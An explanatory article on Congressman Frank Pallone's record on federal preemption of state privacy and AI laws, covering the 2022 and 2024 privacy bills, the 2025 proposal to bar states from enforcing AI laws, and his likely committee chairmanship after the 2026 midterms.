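# Frank Pallone on federal preemption of state privacy and AI laws

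## Frank Pallone's role and the terms of the dispute

Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is the ranking member (the minority party's senior member) of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility in the House for consumer privacy law. He chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023, and in both posts he has been a central figure in a long argument over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. About twenty states have general privacy laws and several have laws on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general law on either subject, so any federal bill has to settle what happens to the state laws already in force. Pallone has co-written privacy bills that would have overridden many of them. He has also led the committee's Democrats against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

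### The committee and its next chair

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Based on races called within a week, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, put the new majorities at 250 or more of the 435 House seats and 54 or more of the 100 Senate seats. The party takes control and gains subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

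Pallone is the likely next chair. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) called him "in line to lead" the committee, and he has seniority, which counts for a good deal among House Democrats. But as of early December they had not chosen him. Their Steering and Policy Committee recommends chairs, and the full caucus votes on them. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's choice for speaker, named the Steering and Policy Committee's three co-chairs only on 2 December, and *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2026) described its work as still to begin.

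Term limits could prevent Pallone from remaining the committee's top Democrat. He has held that position since 2015, according to WGAU's *Time for term limits?* (2026), an Associated Press report. House Republicans generally limit their own committee leaders to three terms, a rule that would have ended his run years ago. Democrats voted overwhelmingly against a six-year limit in 2022, but Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that a caucus panel would meet on 4 December to review the idea, among other rule changes. Pallone has called such limits "very undemocratic," and he told the Associated Press in October that he intends to be the next chair or ranking member. A new limit might not affect him if it ignored years already served.

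The House Committee on Energy and Commerce describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. Authorizing committees write the laws under which agencies operate but don't set their budgets. Energy and Commerce handles bills on privacy, consumer protection and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It also handles communications law. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) lists internet access, telecommunications providers, radio spectrum and the federal communications regulators in this area. No House committee is dedicated to AI. Energy and Commerce covers it through its jurisdiction over commerce and consumer protection, but other committees, including Judiciary and Science, also claim jurisdiction.

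A chair sets the hearing agenda, calls markups (the sessions in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) and directs investigations. A ranking member runs the minority's staff, questions witnesses, offers amendments and writes letters, but the majority can outvote him. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Pallone's staff met over four months with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and other companies to ask about the energy use and environmental effects of data centers. As ranking member, he could only ask for this information, while a chair with subpoena power can compel an answer. On the House Oversight Committee, according to K&L Gates, the chair needs only to consult the ranking member before moving from a voluntary letter to a subpoena. Each committee adopts its own rules at the start of a Congress, so Pallone's powers as chair would depend on the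 rules Energy and Commerce adopts in January.

The chair's most useful power over preemption may be choosing the text from which a markup starts. Members who want to add or remove a clause overriding state laws must then find a majority to amend that text.

A major bill often begins as a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing it. A subcommittee then holds a hearing. In September 2026, for instance, the committee's environment subcommittee took up a discussion draft on drinking water infrastructure. The subcommittee may hold a markup and send the amended bill to the full committee, which holds its own markup and votes on whether to report the bill to the House. The majority's leaders then decide whether to bring the bill to the floor, which usually happens after the Rules Committee sets the time for debate and decides which amendments members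 may offer. Leaders can skip some of these steps, and a bill can fail at any of them. Duball recalls in *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* that the bipartisan privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 stalled at different points.

Passing the House is also easier than getting a bill through the Senate and signed into law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a Democratic majority of 54 would need six Republicans. The bill would then need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Any privacy law in the next two years will therefore have to be acceptable to a fair number of Republicans, and preemption is what they have most consistently asked for.

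### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state forbids companies to sell health data, such as readings from a glucose-tracking app. Congress then passes a weaker law that lets companies sell the readings if they disclose the sale. Whether the state's ban survives depends on how Congress has written the preemption clause.

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, so the ban survives and the app company can obey both laws by not selling. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed, so it overrides the ban and leaves only the disclosure rule.

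| | Before the federal law | Disclosure rule as a floor | Disclosure rule as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident of the state with the ban | No company may sell her readings | No company may sell her readings | A company may sell them if it discloses the sale |
| Resident of a state with no such law | A company may sell his readings without telling him | A company may sell them if it discloses the sale | A company may sell them if it discloses the sale |

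A resident of a state with no law of its own gains the same protection whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A ceiling takes protection away only from people in states with stronger laws, such as a ban, which is one reason resistance to preemption is strongest in the states that have legislated most.

If Congress itself banned the sale of glucose readings, the woman would lose nothing today under a federal ceiling, and the man would gain a protection that his own legislature never passed. But if companies later stopped selling the readings and started using them to set prices, her state might be unable to respond, and she would have to wait for Congress. Pallone has been willing to bargain over a ceiling when the federal rule is strong, as in this example, but has fought it when the rule is weak.

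A federal statute can override state law on some subjects and leave it in place on others. The health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 leave stricter state laws in place. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaces most state laws on commercial email, with an exception for state rules against deception.

### Who enforces the rule, and what the rule demands

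Suppose the app company illegally sells the woman's readings. Under most privacy laws, she can complain to the FTC or her state's attorney general and hope that one of them brings a case. A private right of action would let her sue the company herself.

Supporters of private suits point out that agencies have small staffs, many other duties and leaders who change with elections. An agency can also decline to act. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy to expect the new Congress to examine the FTC's inaction on AI and privacy as well as its enforcement. Business groups answer that class actions reward lawyers for finding technical violations that hurt nobody, and that small companies settle weak claims because fighting them costs more. They add that when many courts interpret one statute, they can reach different results, which brings back some of the inconsistency that a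 preemptive national law was supposed to remove.

Enforcement by state attorneys general falls between these two arrangements. It adds dozens of enforcers who do not answer to the president, but individuals must still wait for an official to act. The choice of enforcer is also separate from the question of whose law applies, because Congress could override a state's privacy statute and still let that state's attorney general enforce the federal one.

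The other recurring dispute concerns what companies may do with data. Notice and consent permits a data practice once the company has disclosed it and the user agrees or does not object. Data minimization limits companies to collecting and using the data needed for permitted purposes. Under notice and consent, the maker of the glucose app could also collect the user's contact list if the privacy policy disclosed this and the user tapped "agree." Under data minimization, that agreement may make no difference, since tracking glucose does not require contacts.

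Critics of notice and consent argue that hardly anyone reads the policies, and that people who need a service will agree to whatever comes with it. Opponents of strict minimization object that lawmakers must decide in advance which purposes count, and may rule out uses that customers would have welcomed or that pay for a free product. Two bills that both use the words "reasonably necessary" can also differ greatly in effect, depending on what the data must be necessary for. If it must be necessary for the service the user asked for, the rule constrains the company. If it can be necessary for any purpose the company has disclosed, the company can justify collecting more data by disclosing more purposes, which makes the rule more like notice and consent.

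### Why the states have laws and Congress does not

Congress has passed privacy laws one sector at a time, covering health records in 1996, children's online data in 1998 and financial data in 1999. Most of what an ordinary app, shop or data broker collects about an adult falls outside those laws. California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018, and other states followed. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* put the number of state laws at "nearly two dozen" in June 2026, though counts vary with how broad a law must be to qualify.

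Members of both parties have said for years that they want a national law, but they disagree over whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Most Republicans and business groups want preemption without private suits, while Democrats and consumer groups have tended to want private suits and as little preemption as possible. Each side has something to trade, but either can block a bill in the Senate, where it needs 60 votes. A state legislature can usually pass a law by simple majority, often with one party holding both chambers and the governor's office, and it does not have to set rules for other states.

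Delay has probably made the federal bargain harder to reach. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single standard and gives that state's members of Congress a law to defend.

### Three positions on preemption

Supporters of a uniform national ceiling want one set of rules that no state can add to. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's Republican chair until January, takes this view, as do many large companies and advertisers. Data crosses state lines constantly, and a small firm with customers everywhere may have to follow every state's law or pay someone to work out which ones apply. Barbara Cosgrove, the chief privacy officer of the software company Workday, told Duball that without federal protection people's privacy rights "depend on their zip code." Her point is serious because more than half the states have no general privacy law, and their residents would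 gain something from even a modest federal one. The weakness of the position is that a uniform law could still set a low level of protection.

A federal floor would give every American minimum protections and let states add to them. Its supporters' best argument is that state legislatures can amend their laws every year or two, while Congress seldom returns to a privacy statute. The financial privacy law that House Republicans proposed to modernize in 2026 dates from 1999. A ceiling written for today's data practices could bind the states for decades. But a floor would leave companies with all the current state laws and add a federal one, so businesses and most Republicans have little reason to support it.

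Pallone would accept a federal ceiling on state protections, but only if consumers got strong federal rules in return. Responding to the Republican privacy bill of April 2026, he told Duball that a privacy law should give ordinary people more power over companies, and he objected to overriding state protections "at the behest of Big Tech." He also complained that Republicans had lost their way on a strong national law.

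This position leaves him open to criticism from both sides. Advocates of a federal floor can say that he would trade away a permanent state power for federal rules that a later Congress may weaken or a later FTC may ignore. Companies can object that his conditions, above all private lawsuits, would bring back much of the cost and uncertainty they wanted a single standard to remove. The disagreement is over whether any federal law can be strong enough, and stay strong long enough, to justify what the states give up.

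### The main bills

"Moratorium" refers to two unrelated things in Pallone's recent work. The state AI moratorium in the list below concerned the enforcement of state laws, and he opposed it. The data center moratorium is a halt to building AI data centers. Pallone endorsed it in June 2026, and told Siegel a month later that he would try for federal "guardrails" first.

- June 2022: American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), H.R. 8152, a bipartisan general privacy bill.
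- June 2024: American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), H.R. 8818, a second bipartisan general privacy bill.
- May 2025: the state AI moratorium, a House Republican budget provision to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.
- April 2026: SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, a House Republican general privacy bill.

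## Pallone's terms for overriding state privacy laws in 2022 and 2024

Pallone introduced the ADPPA on 21 June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, then the committee's senior Republican. They were joined by the Democratic and Republican leaders of its consumer protection subcommittee, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois and Gus Bilirakis of Florida. Earlier privacy bills had stalled over whether to preempt state laws and whether to allow private lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compared the ADPPA with other recent bills and found that it stood out for doing both.

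### What each party got

Republicans got preemption of state privacy laws in the 2022 bill. McMorris Rodgers (2022), in *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Cathy McMorris Rodgers*, described the work as "plowing the hard ground to legislate for a national standard." The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), in the text the committee approved, would have barred states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act." Nineteen exceptions spared state civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, rules on notifying people of data breaches, and laws on employee records, health information and facial recognition, among others. A state ban on selling readings from a glucose app would probably have survived under the health exception.

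In return, Democrats got data minimization, a rule that a company could collect, use or transfer only the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a service the person had requested, unless it had one of seventeen other permitted purposes. These purposes softened the rule, and the law firm WilmerHale pointed out that the July version added first-party advertising to the list, which let a company use the data it held to advertise to its own customers.

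Democrats also got civil rights rules. The bill would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that denied people equal access to goods or services because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Each year, the largest data holders would have had to assess any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm" and send the assessment to the FTC. The assessment would have described the algorithm's training data and the company's steps to prevent harm in areas such as housing, jobs, health care and credit. The bill's definition of an algorithm included machine learning, so these rules covered AI as well as privacy. Republicans on the committee accepted them in 2022.

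### A right to sue, with conditions

The bill limited the private right of action. If a glucose app sold a woman's readings without her express consent, which the bill generally required before a company passed sensitive data to a third party, she could sue in federal court, alone or as part of a class. But she would first have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to tell her whether they would join the case. It would be unlawful for her lawyer to write to the company asking for money before the 60 days were up.

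If she wanted a court order to stop the sales, she would also have to give the company 45 days' written notice. If the company fixed the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, it could defeat her request, but only once for the same underlying violation. If she won, the court could award her compensatory damages and legal costs, issue an order against the company, and declare her rights. The bill set no fixed sum per violation, so to collect damages she would have to prove what loss the sale had caused her, which is hard when she has lost privacy rather than money.

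She would also have to wait about two and a half years after enactment to sue. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and private suits could begin two years after that. The Congressional Research Service's summary counts the two years from enactment, but the bill's text counts them from the effective date. The sponsors had originally proposed four years.

Some violations would never give her a case:

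- **Rules outside the right to sue.** Individuals could sue over discrimination, poor data security, and denial of their rights to see, correct or delete their data. They could not sue over the general data minimization rule or the algorithm assessments. If the app collected the woman's occupation without any permitted purpose, only the FTC or state officials could take the company to court.
- **Small companies.** She could not sue a company that had less than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of fewer than 50,000 people and earned less than half its revenue from transferring data. A company had to meet all three tests to escape.
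- **Arbitration.** If she had agreed to arbitrate disputes when she signed up, the company could usually hold her to it. The bill voided such agreements only for minors and for claims involving physical harm or gender or partner-based violence.

Pallone had therefore accepted that individuals could not directly enforce the bill's most general limit on data collection, which was central to his case for the bill. In *Pallone Opening Remarks at Bipartisan Hearing on Data Privacy*, Pallone (2023) called data minimization part of "a fundamental shift" away from the "coercive" system of notice and consent.

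### An Illinois face scan and a California opt-out

The ADPPA's preemption clause treated two of the best-known state privacy laws very differently. If a store in Illinois scans a shopper's face without her written consent, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets her sue for a fixed sum without proving a financial loss. The ADPPA listed that act by name among its exceptions, so she could still have brought her state claim. She would not have had to wait two years or notify the FTC, because those conditions applied only to suits under the ADPPA itself.

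Ashkan Soltani, then executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, said the federal bill would take away Californians' right under state law to opt out of having companies use AI to build profiles of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022). The bill's exceptions named only one section of California's general privacy law, the one that lets victims of certain data breaches sue. Californians could still use that section, but the exceptions did not cover the profiling opt-out.

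The clause overrode state laws "covered by the provisions of this Act," so the Californian's lawyer might have persuaded a court that it did not cover a right with no federal counterpart. But the company would have had a strong reply, because the federal bill had its own rules on algorithms and opt-outs. WilmerHale concluded that the ADPPA would still mostly preempt the substance of California's law. In exchange, the Californian would have gained federal protections, including the limits on data collection and the ban on discriminatory uses of data.

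### The committee vote and the case for a floor

The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats. Doris Matsui, also of California, voted yes but said she would oppose the bill on the House floor unless it changed.

In *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, Eshoo (2022) proposed replacing "preemption" with "preservation" and leaving state privacy laws in force unless they were inconsistent with the ADPPA. According to Curi, in *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*, a state law that gave people more protection would not count as inconsistent. The ADPPA would therefore have set a minimum standard. Eshoo cited as precedent the federal health privacy law, which leaves stronger state protections in place. She acknowledged the bill would help much of the country,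 but said she could not say the same for Californians.

State officials made a similar case. California's governor wrote to Pallone the day before the vote to ask for a floor or an exemption for California (Newsom, 2022). He noted that the state's voters had enacted parts of its privacy law, and warned that preemption would stop the state from responding to new problems "in real-time." Ten attorneys general, including California's, also objected to a ceiling because technology changes quickly.

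Pallone voted against Eshoo's amendment. The Hill's *House panel advances landmark federal data privacy bill* quoted him saying it would "reject all of the efforts to come to a compromise" and "would not set a true federal standard." He argued that a floor would cost the bill its Republican support. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022) recorded 8 votes for the amendment and 48 against. The bill itself drew only two votes against, so most of the eight must have voted for it anyway.

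Pallone was probably right about the votes. The Senate was split 50–50, so Democrats needed ten Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had bargained for preemption. But his reply did not address Eshoo's complaint that her constituents would lose rights they already had.

Eggerton reported in *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* that Scott Peters, another California Democrat, wanted more of the state's law in the bill but thought businesses needed one standard. Peters also pointed to ways the federal bill was stronger, such as its ban on targeted advertising to anyone under 17.

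Before the vote, Pallone and McMorris Rodgers made one concession to California, revising their bill to let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal law. But California would no longer have been able to strengthen the rules its agency enforced, and the Los Angeles Times reported doubts about whether Congress could legally authorize a state agency to enforce federal law.

### Objections from industry and Maria Cantwell

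Technology companies wanted broader preemption. The trade association CCIA (2022) welcomed the prospect of uniform standards but objected that the preemption clause left room for state privacy laws that different officials could enforce inconsistently. It also had concerns about private lawsuits.

The bill's text gave that worry some basis. Besides the nineteen exceptions, a separate clause preserved "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief." Companies could reasonably fear years of litigation over which state claims that clause preserved. The sponsors had closed one gap by barring plaintiffs from using a violation of the federal law as an element of a claim under a state's general consumer protection law.

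Pallone argued to businesses that the bill would still improve on the existing situation. He told the committee that it would protect privacy "while also providing certainty to American businesses." The committee report he submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives repeated industry's argument about a patchwork of laws. It cited an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that general privacy laws in every state could impose more than $1 trillion in out-of-state costs over ten years. The estimate assumed fifty separate laws, when only five states had one, so it is little help in judging the cost of the exceptions in Pallone's bill. He kept both the exceptions and the private suits.

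Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the ADPPA was too weak. She criticized its "major enforcement holes," and one of her main objections was to the original four-year wait for private suits. Her own bill would have overridden only state laws that gave less protection, and it would have let people sue without the ADPPA's delay. She also wanted a general ban on harmful uses of data rather than the ADPPA's list of specific prohibited practices.

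The revised House text met part of Cantwell's objection by cutting the delay to two years, but it kept most of the conditions on private suits. Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, defended the bill more broadly in a joint statement that said it struck "a meaningful balance." Cantwell did not endorse the revised text, and without her support the bill had little chance in the Senate.

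### Why the ADPPA got no floor vote

Schakowsky told reporters after the markup that she thought the bill had enough votes to pass the House. Over the summer, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to schedule a vote (EPIC, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). They called the bill a "meaningful compromise" and warned that failing to act could delay progress for years. The ACLU (2022) praised important parts of the bill in a letter to Pallone but asked him to delete or substantially change its preemption of state laws.

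Pelosi, a Californian, controlled the House schedule. On 1 September she praised the committee's work and, according to ACA International (2022), credited Democrats with winning consumers the right to seek damages for privacy violations. But she sided with Newsom and the state's privacy agency on preemption, and promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns. Pallone, who had hoped for a floor vote that month, responded that he was "laser focused on building support for final legislation," but neither he nor his aides described a compromise.

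It is hard to see what the compromise could have been. Pallone had already rejected a federal minimum that states could exceed, because it would lose Republicans, and exempting California would have excluded the most populous state from a national standard. Cantwell's opposition made the problem worse, since Pelosi would have been asking California's members to override their own state's law for a bill the Senate would probably not take up. The ADPPA never reached a vote in the full House. The committee formally reported it on 30 December, four days before Republicans took control of the chamber.

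### The three drafts of APRA

Pallone became ranking member in 2023, when McMorris Rodgers became chair. He continued to promote the ADPPA and its compromises, and that March he told a subcommittee that Congress "simply cannot go another Congress" without a general privacy law. The next major attempt, APRA, appeared as a discussion draft in April 2024. This time the leaders of the main committees in both chambers supported it, including Cantwell.

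At a hearing on 17 April, Pallone argued against adopting the April draft without further improvements, according to *Discussion on American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) Delayed*, a post by the privacy compliance company Clym. A subcommittee approved a substantially revised draft in May. Pallone remained involved in the effort, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech privacy bill hits roadblock with committee hearing delay* named him among the Democrats who had helped draft the proposal.

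The third draft, which the committee posted on 20 June, dropped much of what Democrats had won in 2022. According to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, the draft removed both the section on civil rights and algorithms and the right to opt out when companies used algorithms to make consequential decisions about people. A job applicant, for example, would have lost a proposed right to refuse automated screening. The draft kept the private right of action.

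Pallone responded to the deletions by joining McMorris Rodgers, Bilirakis and Schakowsky in introducing the bill as H.R. 8818 on 25 June, five days later. MediaPost's *House Committee Cancels Privacy Bill Markup* reported that civil rights groups argued the new version would not adequately protect people from discrimination. As a sponsor, Pallone shared responsibility for that version. His own complaint that week was about Republican leaders interfering with the committee.

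His sponsorship suggests that he was willing to advance a preemptive bill without the civil rights section, though he might not have accepted a final law without one. Sponsors often introduce a bill so that a committee can amend it, and Democrats could have tried to restore the section at the markup scheduled for two days later. The markup never took place, so he never cast a vote that would have shown how much he was willing to give up.

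### The cancelled markup

On 27 June 2024, five minutes before the House committee's markup of the American Privacy Rights Act was due to start, a Republican staff member announced that it was canceled, according to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*.

House Republican leaders had opposed the bill even though its lead sponsor was their own party's committee chair. According to techyes' *House energy commerce committee cancels apra privacy bill markup*, Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said the day before that there were "a lot of concerns," including about private lawsuits. Akin Gump also attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to the private right of action. Business groups had objected to that provision too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *APRA Markup Cancelation is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024) called for changes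 on both preemption and private suits, and recommended the approach of Texas and Virginia, where only the attorney general enforces the general privacy law.

In both years, leaders of the House majority rejected a concession that their own party's negotiator had made. In 2022, Pelosi objected to the preemption that Pallone had accepted, and in 2024, Republican leaders objected to the lawsuits that McMorris Rodgers had accepted. Neither bill reached the floor, even though the committee's two senior members had reached an agreement.

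Pallone blamed the Republican leaders and called it "outrageous" that they would interfere with the committee's "bipartisan regular order process," meaning the usual sequence of hearings, markups and votes. McMorris Rodgers had wanted to go ahead with the markup, which supports his account of who stopped it. But the bill also faced opposition from the left. CyberScoop listed anger over the lost civil rights protections alongside the objections from Republicans and industry. Pallone praised McMorris Rodgers and promised to keep working with her. "We're not giving up," he said, but the committee never rescheduled the markup, and H.R. 8818 expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

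## The 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws

Four months after H.R. 8818 expired, House Republicans proposed to override state laws on AI without first passing a federal one. Brett Guthrie, the committee's new chair, released its part of a large tax and budget bill on 11 May 2025 (Hendrix, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025). Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

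### What the ban covered

The section barred only enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws. Maria Cantwell, by then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they would have had little reason to. She opposed the ban, but she also set out which state laws would have survived it.

The ban reached well beyond chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, read "automated decision systems" to include software that materially influences a human decision, such as a program that ranks job applicants for a manager. He also worked through the exceptions, which took some effort because the drafters had nested them inside one another. A state could still have enforced:

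- a general law that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job;
- a requirement that federal law imposed;
- a law meant to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption;
- a reasonable, cost-based fee that applied equally to AI and other systems.

Under the proposal, a job applicant whom screening software rejected because of her race could still have brought a claim under her state's general civil rights law. But nobody could have enforced a state rule requiring employers to tell applicants when AI had screened them, because such a rule applies only to AI. Without that notice, she might never have learned that she had a claim.

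House Republicans changed the text before the floor vote on 22 May. The new version covered AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that imposed criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording made with AI), but the victim could not have sued under a state law written specifically for AI images.

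### Why it was in a budget bill

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. An ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats would probably have asked for consumer protections in return, as they had in the privacy negotiations.

Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aims. Section 43201 contained both the ban and $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, said it made no sense to spend the $500 million while a mass of state laws interfered with the work.

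Zweifel-Keegan predicted that critics would find this link contrived. It does look weak, because a state rule on deepfakes in campaign advertisements has no obvious connection to how the Commerce Department replaces its software.

### The case for a pause

In *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, Guthrie told Privacy Daily that the language came from Obernolte and other task force members. Obernolte agreed that government should regulate AI, but thought the job belonged to Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce. He argued that large companies could cope with many different state laws, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, though that count is a better measure of how fast the states were moving than of what companies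 already had to obey, since it isn't limited to bills that passed.

Obernolte also defended the length of the ban. "No one wants this to be 10 years," he said at a subcommittee hearing on 21 May, according to the transcript (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). He hoped Congress would replace the ban within months, and thought a long ban would push everyone to negotiate. Guthrie also said at the markup that the country needed a national standard, but acknowledged that Congress had not yet produced one.

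Obernolte used privacy as his main example of what happens when Congress waits. He said the states had acted first, felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks," and were now blocking a federal standard. That is a fair account of 2022, when California's officials and its members of Congress helped stop the ADPPA, but not of 2024, when House Republican leaders cancelled the markup of APRA.

A year earlier, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules. In his written testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), he answered the charge that a pause would leave consumers unprotected by arguing that states could still enforce their general laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said such laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other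 context." This was the supporters' best argument, because many of the harms that worry state legislators, including fraud and discrimination, were illegal long before AI.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified at the same hearing that general laws would leave people to pursue slow and costly lawsuits after the damage was done. She added that lawsuits cannot repair some harms.

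Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. It began as a three-year pause, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. That history is some reason to doubt that Congress would have replaced the ban on states enforcing AI laws within months.

### Pallone's amendment and his case against the ban

Pallone tried to delete the ban at the 13–14 May markup with an amendment, COMM19. He called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" and said it would leave states "powerless" against threats from AI. The committee rejected the amendment 29 to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). It then approved the whole communications subtitle, also 29 to 24. The vote on COMM19 is the better measure of opinion on the ban, because the subtitle also covered radio spectrum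 auctions, which Democrats opposed for other reasons.

A week later Pallone was in the Rules Committee, where he had spent the night on the same budget bill, so Kim Schrier of Washington read his statement to the subcommittee. Pallone's main objection was that Republicans were suspending state laws with "absolutely no national bill ready to go" in their place. He agreed that the country needed strong federal AI legislation, but he wanted Congress to write the rules first and then limit any preemption to the subjects those rules covered.

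He also cited the task force's report to argue against its former chair. According to Pallone, the report recommended that Congress study preemption, and advised it to define terms and scope precisely if it overrode state AI laws. But Section 43201(c) covered any AI or automated decision system.

At the markup, Pallone also blamed the technology industry for the lack of a federal privacy law. He said Republicans had refused, at the industry's request, to move the 2024 privacy bill and now wanted to stop the states from acting. Business groups had opposed that bill, but he did not mention that civil rights groups had also objected to its last version.

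His statement also raised the question of who would enforce any federal AI law. He said the Trump administration was firing technical experts and stripping independent commissions of their bipartisan character. This was an argument against relying on federal agencies alone to enforce such a law, whether strong or weak.

### Differences among Democrats

Democrats on the committee opposed the ban for different reasons. Scott Peters of California, who had wanted a single privacy standard in 2022, said preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to the length of the ban, according to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), a summary of the session. Doris Matsui, also of California, objected to any ban on states setting their own consumer protections.

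Lori Trahan of Massachusetts conceded much of the Republicans' premise. She told the May hearing that a patchwork of state laws was "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers," but she objected that the ban would give Congress another reason not to act. Obernolte predicted the opposite, but Trahan's prediction seems more plausible. Companies want a federal law largely because it would free them from differing state rules. If they had received ten years of relief without giving anything up, they would have had less reason to accept federal obligations.

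Later in the hearing, Schrier, speaking for herself, told Republicans they should "first pass essential national protections then deal with preemption," MeriTalk reported. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium, though his spokesman told reporters he would prefer one lasting two to four years. Polis had signed one of the country's broadest AI laws the year before and had since asked Congress to override it.

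### The state laws Pallone said would be lost

In his May statement, Pallone named four kinds of state law that the ban would block. He repeated the first three on 4 June in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Pallone, 2025). The table compares his list with the version of the ban the House passed, using examples from Cantwell's summary.

| Kind of law Pallone named | Example | Effect of the House-passed ban |
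|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that a company is using AI | Utah requires certain businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with generative AI | Blocked |
| Limits on deepfakes in elections | Montana lets candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes shortly before an election | Civil suits and fines blocked, criminal penalties spared |
| Protection when AI affects health care, education, housing or jobs | Colorado requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Blocked, but general civil rights laws still apply |
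| Rules for governments' own use of AI | Maryland forbids state agencies to buy AI that does not meet its safeguards | Probably blocked for purchases of commercial AI |

Pallone's list was mostly accurate, though he left out the exceptions. By 4 June the House had exempted criminal laws from the ban, but he still said without qualification that states would lose their election deepfake laws. He also said the ban would affect laws protecting people "right now." That was true of Utah's law, which had taken effect in May 2024, but Colorado's was not due to take effect until February 2026.

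The ban's effect on government purchasing was less certain. Cantwell thought it would block state rules on buying commercial AI but not rules on AI that a state developed itself. Zweifel-Keegan thought it was unclear how the ban was meant to affect states' internal rules.

Pallone's list omitted other state laws that the ban might have affected. Seventeen states, including California and his home state of New Jersey, let residents opt out of profiling. Cantwell concluded that the ban would stop states from enforcing such provisions against AI systems, though most of their privacy laws would survive. Zweifel-Keegan said the ban might also apply to the Illinois law on face scans and other biometric data, a law the ADPPA had expressly preserved.

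### Was Pallone inconsistent?

Pallone had backed the ADPPA's preemption of state privacy laws in 2022, partly because a single standard would give businesses certainty. Supporters of the state AI moratorium made the same argument in 2025, but he opposed them. They could also have pointed out that the moratorium would expire after ten years, while the ADPPA's preemption had no end date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the fight over privacy laws the "nearest precedent" for the dispute over the moratorium.

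Pallone's positions are hardest to reconcile on California's right to opt out of profiling. He backed the ADPPA even though it threatened that right, then fought the 2025 proposal, which would have made it largely unenforceable.

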